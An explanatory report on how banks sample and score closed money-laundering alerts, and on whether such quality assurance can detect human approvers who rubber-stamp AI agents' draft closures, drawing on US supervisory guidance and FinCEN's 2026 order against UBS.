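# Quality assurance sampling of closed money-laundering alerts, and whether it detects rubber-stamped approvals

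## How an alert is closed and who checks it afterwards

Banks must monitor their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering, the passing of criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses until they look legitimate. Software does most of this monitoring and raises an alert when activity matches a pattern that may be suspicious. Staff look into each alert and either close it, deciding that it needs no further investigation or report, or escalate it for deeper investigation. They close the great majority. When staff close an alert they should have escalated, the mistake rarely leads to a complaint or loss that would expose it, so banks re-investigate a sample of closed alerts to estimate how often the closures were right. This process is called quality assurance, or QA.

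Some banks now give the investigation to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can look things up and carry out several steps unaided. The agent writes the closure and a person approves it. QA then has to detect not only wrong closures but also approvals that people gave without checking the agent's work.

### One alert, from rule to decision

Take an invented customer, a garden centre that pays in $3,000 in cash on ten days out of fifteen. No day's deposit comes near $10,000, the amount above which a US bank must report cash to the Treasury. The total is $30,000, though, and splitting up cash in order to avoid that report is a crime, which US law names structuring. A filter for this pattern, with the same figures, appears among the examples in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use. (The FFIEC is a council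 of federal banking supervisors, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on the subject.)

A first-level analyst picks up the anti-money-laundering (AML) alert and gathers the customer's identity and background file, the account history, the counterparties, device and login data, and any previous alerts. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) lists these as the usual information to gather. The analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. A garden centre with rising deposits in April probably has one, because its takings rise every spring and last year's statements show the same rise. The analyst records this and closes the alert. If the deposits had started the week a new signatory joined the account, and the money had left by wire the next day, the analyst would have escalated the alert.

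The deposits are the same in both versions. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports, said in an FAQ issued jointly with the banking regulators that cash transactions near the $10,000 threshold do not alone oblige a bank to report suspicious activity. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the $10,000 reporting rule. So whether a closure is right depends on the surrounding evidence and on whether anyone looked at it.

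An escalated alert goes to an investigator, who researches it further and recommends for or against filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), which US firms must file with FinCEN when they detect suspicious activity. One person or a committee then makes the final decision. The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. According to FFIEC, that period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the software flags the transaction. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert at the first level, the period therefore normally never starts, and the mistake will not show up as a missed deadline.

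The queue of alerts is long, and software vendors commonly quote false-positive rates of 90% to 95%. FIS, which sells banking software, takes that range from a 2023 estimate by the research firm Datos Insights, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). Banks can shorten the queue by loosening the rules that trigger alerts, but the examination steps in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* warn against setting the volume of alerts solely to suit existing staff.

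How much the analyst must write down is not fully settled. The examiners' manual says banks should document SAR decisions, including the specific reason for filing or not filing. FinCEN has since stated that the law contains no requirement or expectation to document a decision not to file, and that "a short, concise statement" will usually be enough if a bank does so. A notice at the start of the manual's section defers to these newer answers. They cover SAR decisions and do not mention first-level closures, but if a bank need not explain why it did not report a fully investigated case, an ordinary closure probably needs no more explanation, so a re-reviewer may find very little in the file.

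### The same alert with an agent

Now an agent handles the garden centre's alert. It retrieves the evidence that the analyst would have retrieved and writes an agent draft, which proposes a decision and gives the evidence and reasons for it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a thorough draft as having a disposition (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a measure of confidence, a written rationale, citations to the records behind each main claim, and suggested next steps. A person then signs off the draft, with or without reading it, and it becomes the bank's decision.

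| In the file | Analyst works alone | Agent drafts, person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Analyst gathers it | Agent gathers it |
| Written reasons | Analyst writes them | Agent writes them |
| Decision | Analyst makes it | Agent proposes it, approver accepts it |
| Name and time | Analyst's | Approver's |
| Comments | Part of the reasons | Approver's, if any |

When an analyst works alone, the written reasons are weak evidence that the analyst reviewed the alert, because analysts can paste in stock phrases. But an analyst who writes that this April's takings match last April's has probably looked at last April's. When an agent drafts the reasons, even specific details like this come from the agent, and the approver only has to add an acceptance, a name and a time.

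One approver may open last year's statements, find the spring rise, check the account for new signatories and then accept the draft, while another accepts it without making any of these checks. Their two files will contain the same evidence, reasons and decision, and each will record a name and a time.

Vendors build detailed audit trails, but most of the detail is about the AI agent. *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, a paper from Sardine, which sells such agents, calls for a log of every screen the agent opens and every click it makes. For the human reviewer, it calls for a record of who accepted, rejected or escalated the recommendation, with timestamps and with comments "if applicable". An auditor could use these records to tell what the agent consulted, but not whether the approver consulted anything.

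A well-cited draft can also be wrong. On synthetic data, the best version of Torres and colleagues' system reached a citation validity of 0.98 but an F1 score of 0.62 on escalations. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the system's escalations that were correct and the share of alerts needing escalation that it escalated, so at least one of those shares was 62% or lower. Results on synthetic alerts may not carry over to a bank's own alerts, but they show that valid citations are poor grounds for approving a draft without checking it.

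### Approving drafts and closing automatically

A QA sample of automatically closed alerts measures only the system's accuracy. If an agent instead drafts each closure for a person to approve, the sample measures the combined result of the agent's draft and the person's review. If the approver accepts every draft unread, the alerts are in effect closed automatically, even though the records name a person as approver.

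Sardine recommends starting with drafts and later letting the agent decide some lower-risk alerts itself, once the team is confident in it, while a compliance officer reviews a sample. Sardine's reported accuracy may not be a sound basis for that confidence, because it comes from compliance officers confirming the agent's recommendations, and the figure of 100% precision concerns approvals of new customers in identity checks, not money-laundering alerts. If the officers could see the recommendation, as the paper's account of "double-checking" suggests, the figure measures how often they agreed with the agent, and an officer who agreed with every recommendation would also produce 100%.

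*How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, by the consultancy McKinsey, describes a more automated process in which AI agents take investigations from alert to closure and quality assurance checks a sample. In this process, staff handle only the hardest exceptions, typically under 15% to 20% of the total, and one person can supervise 20 or more agents.

How far banks have gone is difficult to establish. No supervisor appears to have published a count, and most of what is public comes from vendors' or banks' announcements:

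- FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts, as Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported.
- FIS put its agent on general sale to US banks in October 2026, with Amalgamated Bank deploying it. The product is draft-and-approve: no case closes without an analyst's explicit confirmation, The Paypers reports.
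- Starling, a British bank, has an agent that investigates an alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds. According to The Paypers, the bank has not disclosed how far people review those decisions, so it is unclear on which side of the line the system falls.
- At Commerzbank in Germany, an executive says that "all judgments remain with our team", a remark from a McKinsey report that The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* quotes.

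The research literature does not fill the gap. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) coded 49 relevant sources but cautions against reading them as 49 live deployments. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation reported clean figures for time per decision, cost per decision or calibration (whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy).

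The time savings that banks expect affect how much an approver can read. An article in The Paypers reports Amalgamated's forecast that the FIS agent will cut first-level review time by more than 90%. It also cites research by another vendor, AnChain.AI, that analysts spend 40% to 60% of investigation time assembling data. The figures come from different sources, so combining them gives only a rough estimate, but an alert that used to take 20 minutes would have included 8 to 12 minutes of analysis and writing, and the whole review would now take under 2 minutes. The agent also does the writing, so some of the lost time is harmless, but it is hard to cut a review from 20 minutes to 2 without also reducing the time spent on judgement. The Tribune reports a smaller saving claimed by McKinsey, a cut of more than 40% in human processing time. If data gathering takes 40% to 60% of the time, a bank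 could save that much by automating only the gathering.

### Quality control, QA and independent testing

Three kinds of check surround a closure, and banks do not always use the names consistently.

| | When | Who | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Before the decision is final | Usually the operating team | Correct this decision |
| Quality assurance | After the decision is final | Usually compliance staff | Estimate how good the decisions are |
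| Independent testing | Periodically | Internal audit, outside auditors or other independent parties | Judge the whole programme, QA included |

Sign-off on an agent's draft happens at the same stage as quality control and has the same owner. Sardine likens it to the "four eyes" principle, which requires two people to review a decision. But here the agent replaces one of the two people, so if the remaining reviewer doesn't read the draft, nobody has. The next check is quality assurance (QA).

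Independent testing is further removed from the daily work on alerts. US law requires it but sets no frequency; FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. Testers report directly to the board or to a committee made up mainly of outside directors. The manual's list of what they may examine includes the accuracy and completeness of filed or prepared SARs but does not mention closed alerts. However, testers must also judge whether the bank's process for finding suspicious activity is adequate.

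A QA team normally could not also serve as the independent tester under a rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026. Staff who report directly or indirectly to the bank's anti-money-laundering officer would generally not count as independent, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that the proposal keeps independent testing as one of four pillars of a compliance programme. The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the package as proposed rules in late October.

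### What rubber-stamping is

Rubber-stamping means signing off without examining the evidence, whether or not the decision is right. An approver who reads the agent's summary but opens none of the records behind it is also rubber-stamping, because the summary is the agent's account of the evidence and the approver is there to catch errors in that account.

Attention and correctness can combine in four ways:

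| | Closure is right | Closure is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approver was careful | Approver checked the evidence and agreed | Approver checked and misjudged, or the evidence was incomplete |
| Approver was perfunctory | Agent was right and nobody checked | Agent was wrong and nobody checked |

A competent re-reviewer can tell from the file, within limits, whether a closure was right. FFIEC calls the decision to file a SAR "an inherently subjective judgment", and two good investigators will sometimes disagree about a closure as well. The re-reviewer cannot in general tell whether the approver read the file. A wrong closure that a careful approver let through looks the same as a wrong closure that nobody read, and right closures look alike too. If 2 in 100 of the agent's proposed closures are wrong, an approver who approves them all unread will still be right 98 times in 100, and most of the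 sampled files will show a sound decision with good reasons and the approver's name.

An override, where the human decision differs from the agent's draft, suggests that the approver engaged with the alert, as does a comment about something the draft left out. Signs of inattention are rarer and less reliable. Accepting a draft that cites another customer's records suggests inattention, but a tired approver who did read the file can also miss the error. The absence of overrides and comments shows little either way, since a careful approver has no reason to change a good draft and may have nothing to add.

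## How closed alerts are sampled and at what rates

What a QA team can conclude from a sample of closed alerts depends on how it drew the sample.

### Choosing the population

To measure wrong closures, the quality assurance team has to sample closed alerts, not escalated ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, applies the same logic to loans. Its booklet for examiners, *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), suggests looking for bad loans that a bank failed to classify as bad by sampling from all the loans it did not classify.

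*AML quality control* (Biery, 2024) reports advice from Josh Hawkins, who heads a financial crimes unit at Abrigo, a company that sells compliance software and advice to banks. Hawkins thinks banks should typically review a higher share of cases (the deeper investigations that follow an escalation) than of alerts, because cases take more complex research. That makes sense if the aim is to improve difficult work, but it does less to find wrong closures. A case has already had a second look, and Hawkins notes that SARs then typically go past a committee and the bank's compliance officer, while a first-level closure usually gets neither the second look nor the later review.

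When an agent proposes closing an alert and the approver escalates it instead, the alert is left out of the population of closed alerts, along with the evidence that the approver caught something. A bank that wants to know how often its approvers catch wrongly proposed closures has to keep these overrides and check them separately.

The population also needs start and end dates. The OCC warns examiners that a sample describes only the period they drew it from. In one example, examiners test only the last six months of mortgages because the bank changed its appraisal controls six months ago. Likewise, if an agent's vendor swaps the underlying language model on the 15th, the closures before and after that date come from two systems, and a single error rate for the month averages the rates of both.

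Unit21, which sells monitoring software, recommends in *QA* that its customers filter out alerts that reviewers have already sampled, so that nobody checks them twice. But if a team first removes the riskiest closures for special attention and then draws a random sample from the rest, that sample represents only the rest, not all closed alerts.

### Splitting the closures into groups

A QA team can group closures by the rule that raised the alert, the customer's risk rating or the person who signed off. If an agent drafted the closures, the team can also group them by agent version. Sampling from each group keeps small categories from being left out of the sample by chance.

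The OCC gives an example with 20,000 loans from three channels of 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000. The examiners need a sample of 29, which they divide in proportion to channel size and round up, giving 18, 8 and 5 loans. They can use this sample to draw a conclusion about all 20,000 loans together, but not about the smallest channel alone, because they saw only five of its loans. To judge each channel separately, they must treat each as its own population and draw a full sample from it.

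When QA teams report results by person, a sample large enough to describe the whole team may be far too small to describe one approver. This matters because rubber-stamping is something individual approvers do.

### Random, risk-weighted and targeted samples

| Sample | How the bank draws it | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every closure has the same chance of selection | An error rate for the whole population |
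| Risk-weighted | At random within each group, with a higher rate in riskier groups | An error rate for the whole population, after weighting each group by its size |
| Targeted | Reviewers choose closures that look likely to be wrong | A list of errors, but no error rate |

The OCC calls targeted sampling "judgmental sampling" and forbids examiners to extrapolate from it. In its example, examiners check whether a bank has wrongly kept counting interest on 100 doubtful or overdue loans. They pick 24, including all four loans in the two riskiest categories, and find five errors. They may report that they found five errors in the 24 loans sampled, but not that about 21% of the 100 loans are wrong, because they deliberately included all four of the riskiest loans and all four turned out to be errors.

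A risk-weighted sample can produce an error rate, but only if someone does the weighting. Suppose a bank closes 10,000 alerts in a month, 1,000 of them on high-risk customers, and re-reviews 250 random closures from each group. The reviewers find 10 wrong closures in the high-risk group and 2 in the other. The raw result is 12 in 500, or 2.4%. The rates within the groups are 4% and 0.8%, which imply about 40 wrong closures among the 1,000 and 72 among the 9,000, or 112 in all. The weighted error rate is therefore 1.1%, less than half the raw figure. Most of the estimated wrong closures are also in the low-risk group, although the reviewers found only two there, so a bank that looked only at high-risk customers would never have come across them. (An estimate that rests on two errors is very rough, of course.)

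Sampling analysts at different rates distorts the pooled error rate in the same way. If QA checks 30% of a new analyst's closures and 5% of an experienced colleague's, the pooled rate mostly reflects the new analyst's work.

For targeted and risk-weighted samples, Hawkins lists criteria that banks often use: the reason for the alert, the customer's occupation or type of business, the size of the transactions, and where the money came from or went. These criteria describe the customer or the activity rather than how the approver worked, which made sense when one analyst did everything. With agent drafts, a bank could also target approvals that look hasty in the activity logs, or closures where the agent proposed escalation but the approver closed the alert. The OCC suggests a test similar to the second option for credit-score overrides, sampling loans that were approved despite scoring below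 the cutoff.

### Making the draw and assigning reviewers

Unit21 describes how teams sample closed alerts by hand. The QA lead exports the month's alerts to a spreadsheet, shuffles the rows with a random function, and works down the list until the sample includes the intended share of each assignee's alerts. In Unit21's own product, the lead filters the alerts, for example to those analysts closed in October from the top-priority queue, sets a sampling percentage for each person or for the whole programme, and moves the selected alerts into a separate queue for the QA team.

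The manual method gives a random sample only if the lead takes the shuffled rows in order, without skipping files that look long or awkward. The OCC says that choosing items by judgement invalidates any inference about the population, even when the sample is the right size. It also tells examiners who use a spreadsheet to save the random numbers immediately as a fixed file, because the spreadsheet generates new ones each time someone opens it and nobody could then reproduce the draw.

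The lead should draw the sample after the closures are final, because approvers who knew which alerts QA would pick could read those and approve the rest without reading them.

Then the lead assigns reviewers. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority expects banks to review alert clearance independently (*Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting*, 2023). At a minimum, that should mean nobody re-reviews a closure they signed off. Small banks may struggle with this because, as Biery notes, the same staff often work the alerts and review them. Where a bank has several reviewers, it makes sense to assign files to them at random too. Otherwise an investigator whose work always goes to the strictest reviewer will look worse than the others.

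Unit21 has seen weekly, monthly and quarterly review cycles. Hawkins recommends reviewing work the month after staff have done it, perhaps weekly for higher-risk activity, and warns against falling six to ten months behind. When a reviewer finds a wrong closure late, the suspicious activity may have continued in the meantime, and the bank will not have reported any of it. Delay also gives a careless approver, or a faulty agent, more time to repeat the mistake.

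### Widening the sample after a failure

When examiners find errors and want to test more items, the OCC requires them to draw a new sample instead of adding to the old one. In the three-channel example, the two exceptions are both among the five loans from the smallest channel, so the examiners might draw a fresh sample from that channel alone. The booklet also tells examiners to look for the root cause of the exceptions and to check whether seemingly isolated errors share one.

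The cause of a wrong closure determines where to look next. Hawkins suggests reviewing a higher percentage of an employee's alerts after recent quality problems, until the error rate falls. This works well when the employee made the mistake. When an agent drafted the closure, the mistake may have started with the agent, which could be repeating it in every similar alert, no matter who approves them. Checking more of one investigator's closures would then miss the same errors in everyone else's. After a wrong closure on a cash-deposit alert, for example, the bank would do better to draw two new samples, one from the investigator's other sign-offs and one from the agent's other cash-deposit closures across the whole team.

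### The rates that companies state

Hawkins gives the most specific figures. A bank might review 100% of a new employee's alerts during training and soon afterwards, then drop to 5–10% once the employee consistently meets the quality target. He calls this quality control, but the reviews take place the month after the decision, so they are QA as defined here.

Unit21 gives no standard sampling rate. It says teams set rates by each analyst's tenure and record and by how many files the quality team can handle. Its example uses 30% for a new analyst and 5% for an experienced one, but these numbers only illustrate how to use a spreadsheet. A Mondaq article on transaction monitoring likewise recommends smaller samples for the most senior analysts and larger ones for junior or new staff.

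These figures are weak evidence of what banks do. Hawkins is giving advice, his employer sells compliance services, and Unit21 charges extra for its sampling feature. Neither company offers data on how many wrong closures a 5% or 10% sample finds. Both agree that a person with a good record needs less checking, which fits a human-only team reasonably well because an analyst's past closures reflect that analyst's own work.

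The principle fits agent drafts much less well. An investigator who approves every draft unread has the same error rate as the agent. If that rate is 2%, it may well meet the bank's quality target and move the investigator down to the lowest sampling rate. A more careful colleague who corrected half of the agent's errors would have a 1% error rate and be sampled at the same rate. A good record on agent drafts therefore mostly reflects the agent's accuracy.

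QA capacity also affects the sampling rate. Unit21's software displays the total number of selected alerts so that the team lead can avoid assigning more than the team can review. This is practical, but a bank can end up with a rate that suits its staffing and then describe it as risk-based.

### What supervisors ask for

The procedures in FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the US examiners' manual, set no number or percentage for the examiners' samples or the bank's. Examiners choose their sample size based on factors such as weaknesses in the bank's monitoring, its overall risk, earlier findings, recent mergers and the quality of its audits, and they record their reasons. FFIEC's *Appendix O*, the manual's appendix of testing tools, describes reports that examiners can request, such as a list of cash transactions of $7,000 or more, but it gives no sample sizes either.

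Examiners also sample different material from QA. They pick customer accounts, read two or three months of statements for unusual activity, and check whether the bank's monitoring had caught it. This can expose suspicious activity that never raised an alert, which a sample of closed alerts cannot do. They also sample management's decisions on whether to file a SAR and assess whether those decisions are reasonable and supported. These are the final decisions on investigated cases, so the sample would miss an alert that an analyst wrongly closed at the first level, although the account review might find it.

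The overview page of FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* tells examiners not to criticise a bank for failing to file a SAR if the bank has an established process for SAR decisions and followed it, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A bank therefore has more reason to show that it follows a sampling process than to show that its sample is big enough to find many mistakes.

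Independent testing adds another review, but it also has no set sampling rate. FFIEC says no specific regulatory requirements govern the test's design, though it asks examiners to consider whether the test covers the management of alerts. FFIEC's *BSA/AML Independent Testing* suggests more frequent testing after a bank has found errors or deficiencies.

In Hong Kong, the HKMA is more explicit that banks should run an assurance programme over alert clearance. It wants the level of review to be "commensurate" with the size of the business, the complexity of the review process and the volume of alerts, but its paragraph on this gives no percentage. It also expects evidence that staff considered each alert individually, and warns against "pre-defined answers". An agent's drafts could fully meet this expectation even if no person had considered the alerts.

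The OCC's booklet does give sample sizes, but it is for examiners and does not bind banks. Examiners choose the error rate they want to rule out and how confident they want to be, then look up a sample size, which ranges from 22 to 459 items. For large populations, the sample size does not depend on the population size. By this method, a bank with 1,000 closures a month and a bank with 10,000 would need samples of the same size for the same assurance. A 5% rule would give the first bank 50 files and the second 500. A percentage is therefore a poor measure of the assurance a sample gives, even though QA teams usually describe their sampling that way.

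Examiners may now do less of their own testing at smaller US banks. The OCC's procedures for community banks let them raise or reduce their scrutiny according to the bank's risk and how far they can rely on its independent testing (OCC, 2025). A newsletter for community banks says examiners can decide how much transaction testing to do, or do only analytical reviews (PCBB, 2026). When they do only analytical reviews, oversight depends more on the bank's own samples.

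### Why the 2026 model guidance does not fill the gap

Supervisors' guidance on statistical models might also have covered agents. Since 2011 US supervisors have had guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risk that the models banks use for lending, pricing and monitoring are wrong or that staff misuse them. On 17 April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced most of it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 (CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, 2026). They also retired a 2021 interagency statement on anti-money-laundering risk management.

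The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes how a bank can validate a model before using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The result can be odd, as with the garden centre's alert. The guidance would cover a statistical model that raised the alert, but not a fixed rule on cash totals, because deterministic rules without statistical theory behind them do not count as models. In either case, it does not cover the agent that reads the evidence and proposes the closure.

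Banks still need controls on agents. The same footnote leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management and governance, which controls suit tools outside the guidance, and the agencies can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. Covering agents would not have settled much, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves, according to a critical opinion piece in American Banker (2026). The agencies said they would ask for public information on AI models, including agentic ones, according to KPMG (2026), and in July CRA still described that request as planned.

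For now, the QA sample will probably have to serve partly as model validation. A bank can validate a lending model by waiting to see which borrowers default, but wrongly closed alerts seldom come to light on their own. The bank may therefore rely on one QA sample to show both that the agent is accurate and that the approvers are paying attention. Neither the FFIEC's procedures nor SR 26-2 includes guidance on how large that sample should be.

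### An illustrative team

Suppose a bank's agent proposes 10,000 closures a month, investigators override too few to change the totals, and 12 investigators share the approvals equally, at about 833 each. QA re-reviews a random 5%, or about 500 closures, which averages about 42 per investigator. If the bank samples from the whole month's closures without grouping them by investigator, each investigator's number will vary by chance, falling between 30 and 54 in most months. Sampling 5% of each investigator's closures separately would fix it at about 42.

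If a re-review takes 20 minutes, the cost at different rates is as follows:

| Sampling rate | Re-reviews a month | Per investigator | Reviewer hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | about 42 | about 167 |
| 10% | 1,000 | about 83 | about 333 |
| 100% | 10,000 | about 833 | about 3,333 |

The 5% sample takes roughly one full-time reviewer. Reviewing every closure would take about 20, which is more people than the bank employs to approve them, and would cancel much of the saving from using an agent.

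Suppose two of the 12 investigators are new and the bank samples them at 30%, the rate in Unit21's example, while keeping the other ten at 5%. That means 500 re-reviews for the two newcomers and 417 for the other ten. If QA can handle only 500, the bank has to hire another reviewer, lower the newcomers' rate or stop checking its experienced investigators.

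## What the re-reviewer scores

A re-reviewer reads the file for each sampled closure and fills in a scorecard. The scorecard determines what the bank counts as an error, and so what its error rate means.

### Items, weights and the pass mark

A bank could ask its re-reviewers for a single verdict of pass or fail. Berkovic, in *AML Quality Assurance*, a guide from Sphinx, which sells AI agents for compliance work, argues that such verdicts lose their meaning within a couple of quarters and recommends scoring separate items. The items also need weights, according to Unit21's *AML quality assurance checklist* (2024), because a missed escalation matters far more than a typing error in a note. Neither company publishes actual weights or a pass mark, so the points in this example are invented:

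| Item | Question for the re-reviewer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the alert | Did the analyst deal with the concern that raised the alert? | 20 |
| Evidence | Did the analyst check the relevant records, including related accounts and earlier alerts? | 20 |
| Customer profile | Did the analyst compare the activity with what the bank knows about the customer? | 15 |
| Decision | Does the evidence support closing the alert? | 30 |
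| Narrative | Could someone new to the case follow the reasons? | 10 |
| Deadline | Did the analyst close the alert within the bank's time limit? | 5 |

A file needs 85 points to pass. It fails regardless of its score if the analyst should have escalated the alert.

Without the automatic fail, a file with a wrong decision can still pass. If a team weights the six items equally and sets the pass mark at 80, a file with a wrong decision and five perfect items scores 83. Giving the decision more weight helps, but a re-reviewer who is unsure may award half of its 30 points, and the file then passes with 85. The average across files can also stay high despite a wrong decision. If 49 files are perfect and one fails automatically and scores zero, the average is 98. A bank should therefore report the number of wrong closures separately from the average score.

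The deadline on this scorecard is the bank's own, not the legal period for filing a SAR.

### Five kinds of error

Berkovic sorts errors by what the bank has to do about them. The garden centre from the first section can illustrate all five kinds:

| Error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | A new signatory joined in the week the deposits began and the money left by wire the next day, but the analyst closed the alert | Reopen the alert and investigate |
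| Right decision on incomplete evidence | The analyst closed the alert because garden centres are busy in April, without opening last April's statements, which do show the same rise | Train the analyst to check |
| Poor documentation | The analyst checked the statements but wrote only "seasonal, close" | Train the analyst to write better notes |
| Missed deadline | The analyst closed the alert correctly after 45 days, when the bank allows 30 | Look at staffing and workflow |
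| Fault in the rule or data | The rule counted every deposit twice, so the alert showed $60,000 | Repair the rule or the data feed |

Berkovic's most serious category covers cases where the bank should have filed a SAR and did not. A first-level closure can be wrong even when no SAR was required, because the analyst only had to decide whether the alert needed a closer look. The re-reviewer should apply the same test and not require proof of a crime.

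Incomplete evidence and poor documentation are hard to tell apart. An analyst who opened last year's statements and one who guessed could both write "seasonal, close". To find out which happened, the re-reviewer has to ask the analyst or look for another record of what the analyst opened.

When an agent drafted the closure, a mistake can be both a fault in the agent and a lapse by the approver who let it through. If the form has a single field for the person responsible, the re-reviewer will probably enter the approver's name, since it is the only one in the file. The bank may then retrain the approver and leave the agent unchanged. Separate fields for the agent version and the approver would avoid this.

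### What FinCEN found at UBS

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's US brokerage, must monitor accounts and file SARs even though it is not itself a bank. On 3 August 2026, FinCEN fined it $125 million, the largest civil fine against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act (Stempel, 2026, *UBS hit with record $125m US money laundering fine*). The firm had already paid $14.5 million in 2018 over similar failures.

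In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), UBS admits that between January 2019 and June 2023 it failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires worth over $10.5 billion. Most of the order concerns activity that raised no alert, which a review of closed alerts cannot detect, but a few pages describe how staff handled alerts.

Until March 2021 staff compiled a report of wires through commodities accounts by hand, once a quarter at best. Code in a spreadsheet was supposed to flag households that moved more than $300,000 in foreign-currency wires within a month. It undercounted the wires for about two years, and hundreds of transactions raised no alert as a result. FinCEN blamed a lack of quality control over the report. After a question from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, UBS went back over the missed transactions and finished in 2021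 without filing a single SAR. Four of the customers in that exercise were these:

- A Venezuelan financial institution. The main reason for escalating the alert was that nobody knew who had sent certain wires. The branch did not reply to a request for the information, and the investigator never obtained it, despite noting that the account posed heightened risks.
- A customer in Mexico. The main concern was pass-through activity, in which money enters an account and soon leaves again. The investigator did no meaningful analysis of it.
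- A customer whose owner was under investigation for money laundering and tax evasion. A UBS affiliate had already decided to stop dealing with this customer, but the investigator did no meaningful analysis of the transactions in light of the bad news.
- A customer with Venezuelan owners that sent wires to an unregistered currency exchanger. The investigator did not look into the circuitous flow of the money or its purpose.

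The first two files fail the first item on the scorecard, which is worth 20 points under the invented weights. A file that loses only those points scores 80, so it passes if the pass mark is 80 and fails if it is 85. A bank could reasonably add a second automatic fail for files that don't address the reason for the alert.

UBS also closed some alerts without investigating them. The handmade report sometimes picked up wires from other kinds of account, and staff closed these alerts as "generated in error" or "not in scope of the manual control". Both phrases may have described the report accurately, but nobody checked that another system was monitoring those wires properly, and no system was until at least March 2021. A re-reviewer who only checked that the file gave a reason would have passed these closures. A re-reviewer who checked whether staff had treated similar alerts consistently,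 which is one of Unit21's checks, might also have passed them.

A scorecard should also ask whether the analyst reported any mismatch with the customer profile, as well as whether the analyst consulted it. UBS had one customer on file as a professor at an American institution, with a low risk rating. In 2013 he moved to Russia to work at a technical university that the Russian government supports, and between 2014 and 2022 he received more than $2 million from a Russian account in his own name. Two of the wires raised alerts. Staff closed both without further investigation because public reports linking him to the university explained the Russian money. Those same reports contradicted his profile, but nobody updated it until a review in 2022, after which UBS filed a SAR.

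UBS's internal auditors, the next level of review, also missed the main failing. In 2020 they wrongly found that the firm had adequate controls while it waited for its new monitoring system. An outside consultant later examined a wider set of foreign-currency wires, and UBS filed dozens of SARs on hundreds of transactions, years late.

### What the order requires of QA

UBS must now hire an independent consultant to review its programme, and FinCEN lists what the consultant must analyse. The list includes how second-level investigators follow up the concerns of first-level reviewers. FinCEN's example is whether the investigation of an alert escalated for possible pass-through activity deals with that activity. The consultant must also analyse the "quality assurance, quality control, and/or independent testing" that UBS uses to judge whether this follow-up is consistent and effective. The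 list also covers whether information from alerts and investigations reaches the customer's risk profile.

Berkovic goes too far in reading the passage as naming QA as a required control. The wording "and/or" would allow UBS to rely on quality control or independent testing instead, and the clause sets the scope of one consultant's work at one firm. FinCEN prescribes no scorecard, pass mark or sample size for QA. An earlier consent order that Abrigo describes was just as general, calling for "satisfactory quality control procedures" over clearing alerts at a small bank.

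The consultant must test high-risk customers twice, once at the start and once after UBS has made its changes, and must include some customers whom UBS rated medium or low risk. The second test is a good idea for QA generally because it checks whether the remedy worked. Under the order's timetable, the consultant's main report should arrive around the summer of 2027. FinCEN will waive up to $15 million of the fine to cover what UBS spends on the review and carrying out its recommendations.

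### Scoring a closure that nobody read

The investigators at UBS wrote their own files, so a missing analysis was at least visible as a gap. Now suppose an agent drafts the closure of the garden centre's alert, and the approver accepts the draft after five seconds without reading it. The deposits are innocent. A re-reviewer scores the file:

| Item | What the re-reviewer finds | Whose work | Score |
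|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the alert | The draft lists the ten deposits of $3,000 and explains why structuring is unlikely | Agent | 20 of 20 |
| Evidence | The draft cites two years of statements, the signatories, the logins and earlier alerts | Agent | 20 of 20 |
| Customer profile | The draft compares the deposits with the cash turnover the bank expects | Agent | 15 of 15 |
| Decision | Last April's statements show the same rise | Agent | 30 of 30 |
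| Narrative | The reasons are clear and complete | Agent | 10 of 10 |
| Deadline | The alert closed on the day it appeared | Agent and approver | 5 of 5 |

The file scores 100, and the re-reviewer has marked every item correctly. The deadline is the only scored item the approver affected, and signing quickly earns those points. A colleague who spends 15 minutes on every draft, and sometimes misses the deadline as a result, would score 95 on a late file.

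The scorecard dates from a time when grading the document also meant grading the person who wrote it. Unit21 says that when AI agents work alerts, QA staff review "the agent's work" with a complete audit trail, which is accurate but leaves out the approver. Unit21 also lists identical template wording in unrelated cases as a common documentation fault. This fault used to help expose lazy analysts, but when an agent writes the drafts, QA staff can learn nothing about the approver from whether the wording varies.

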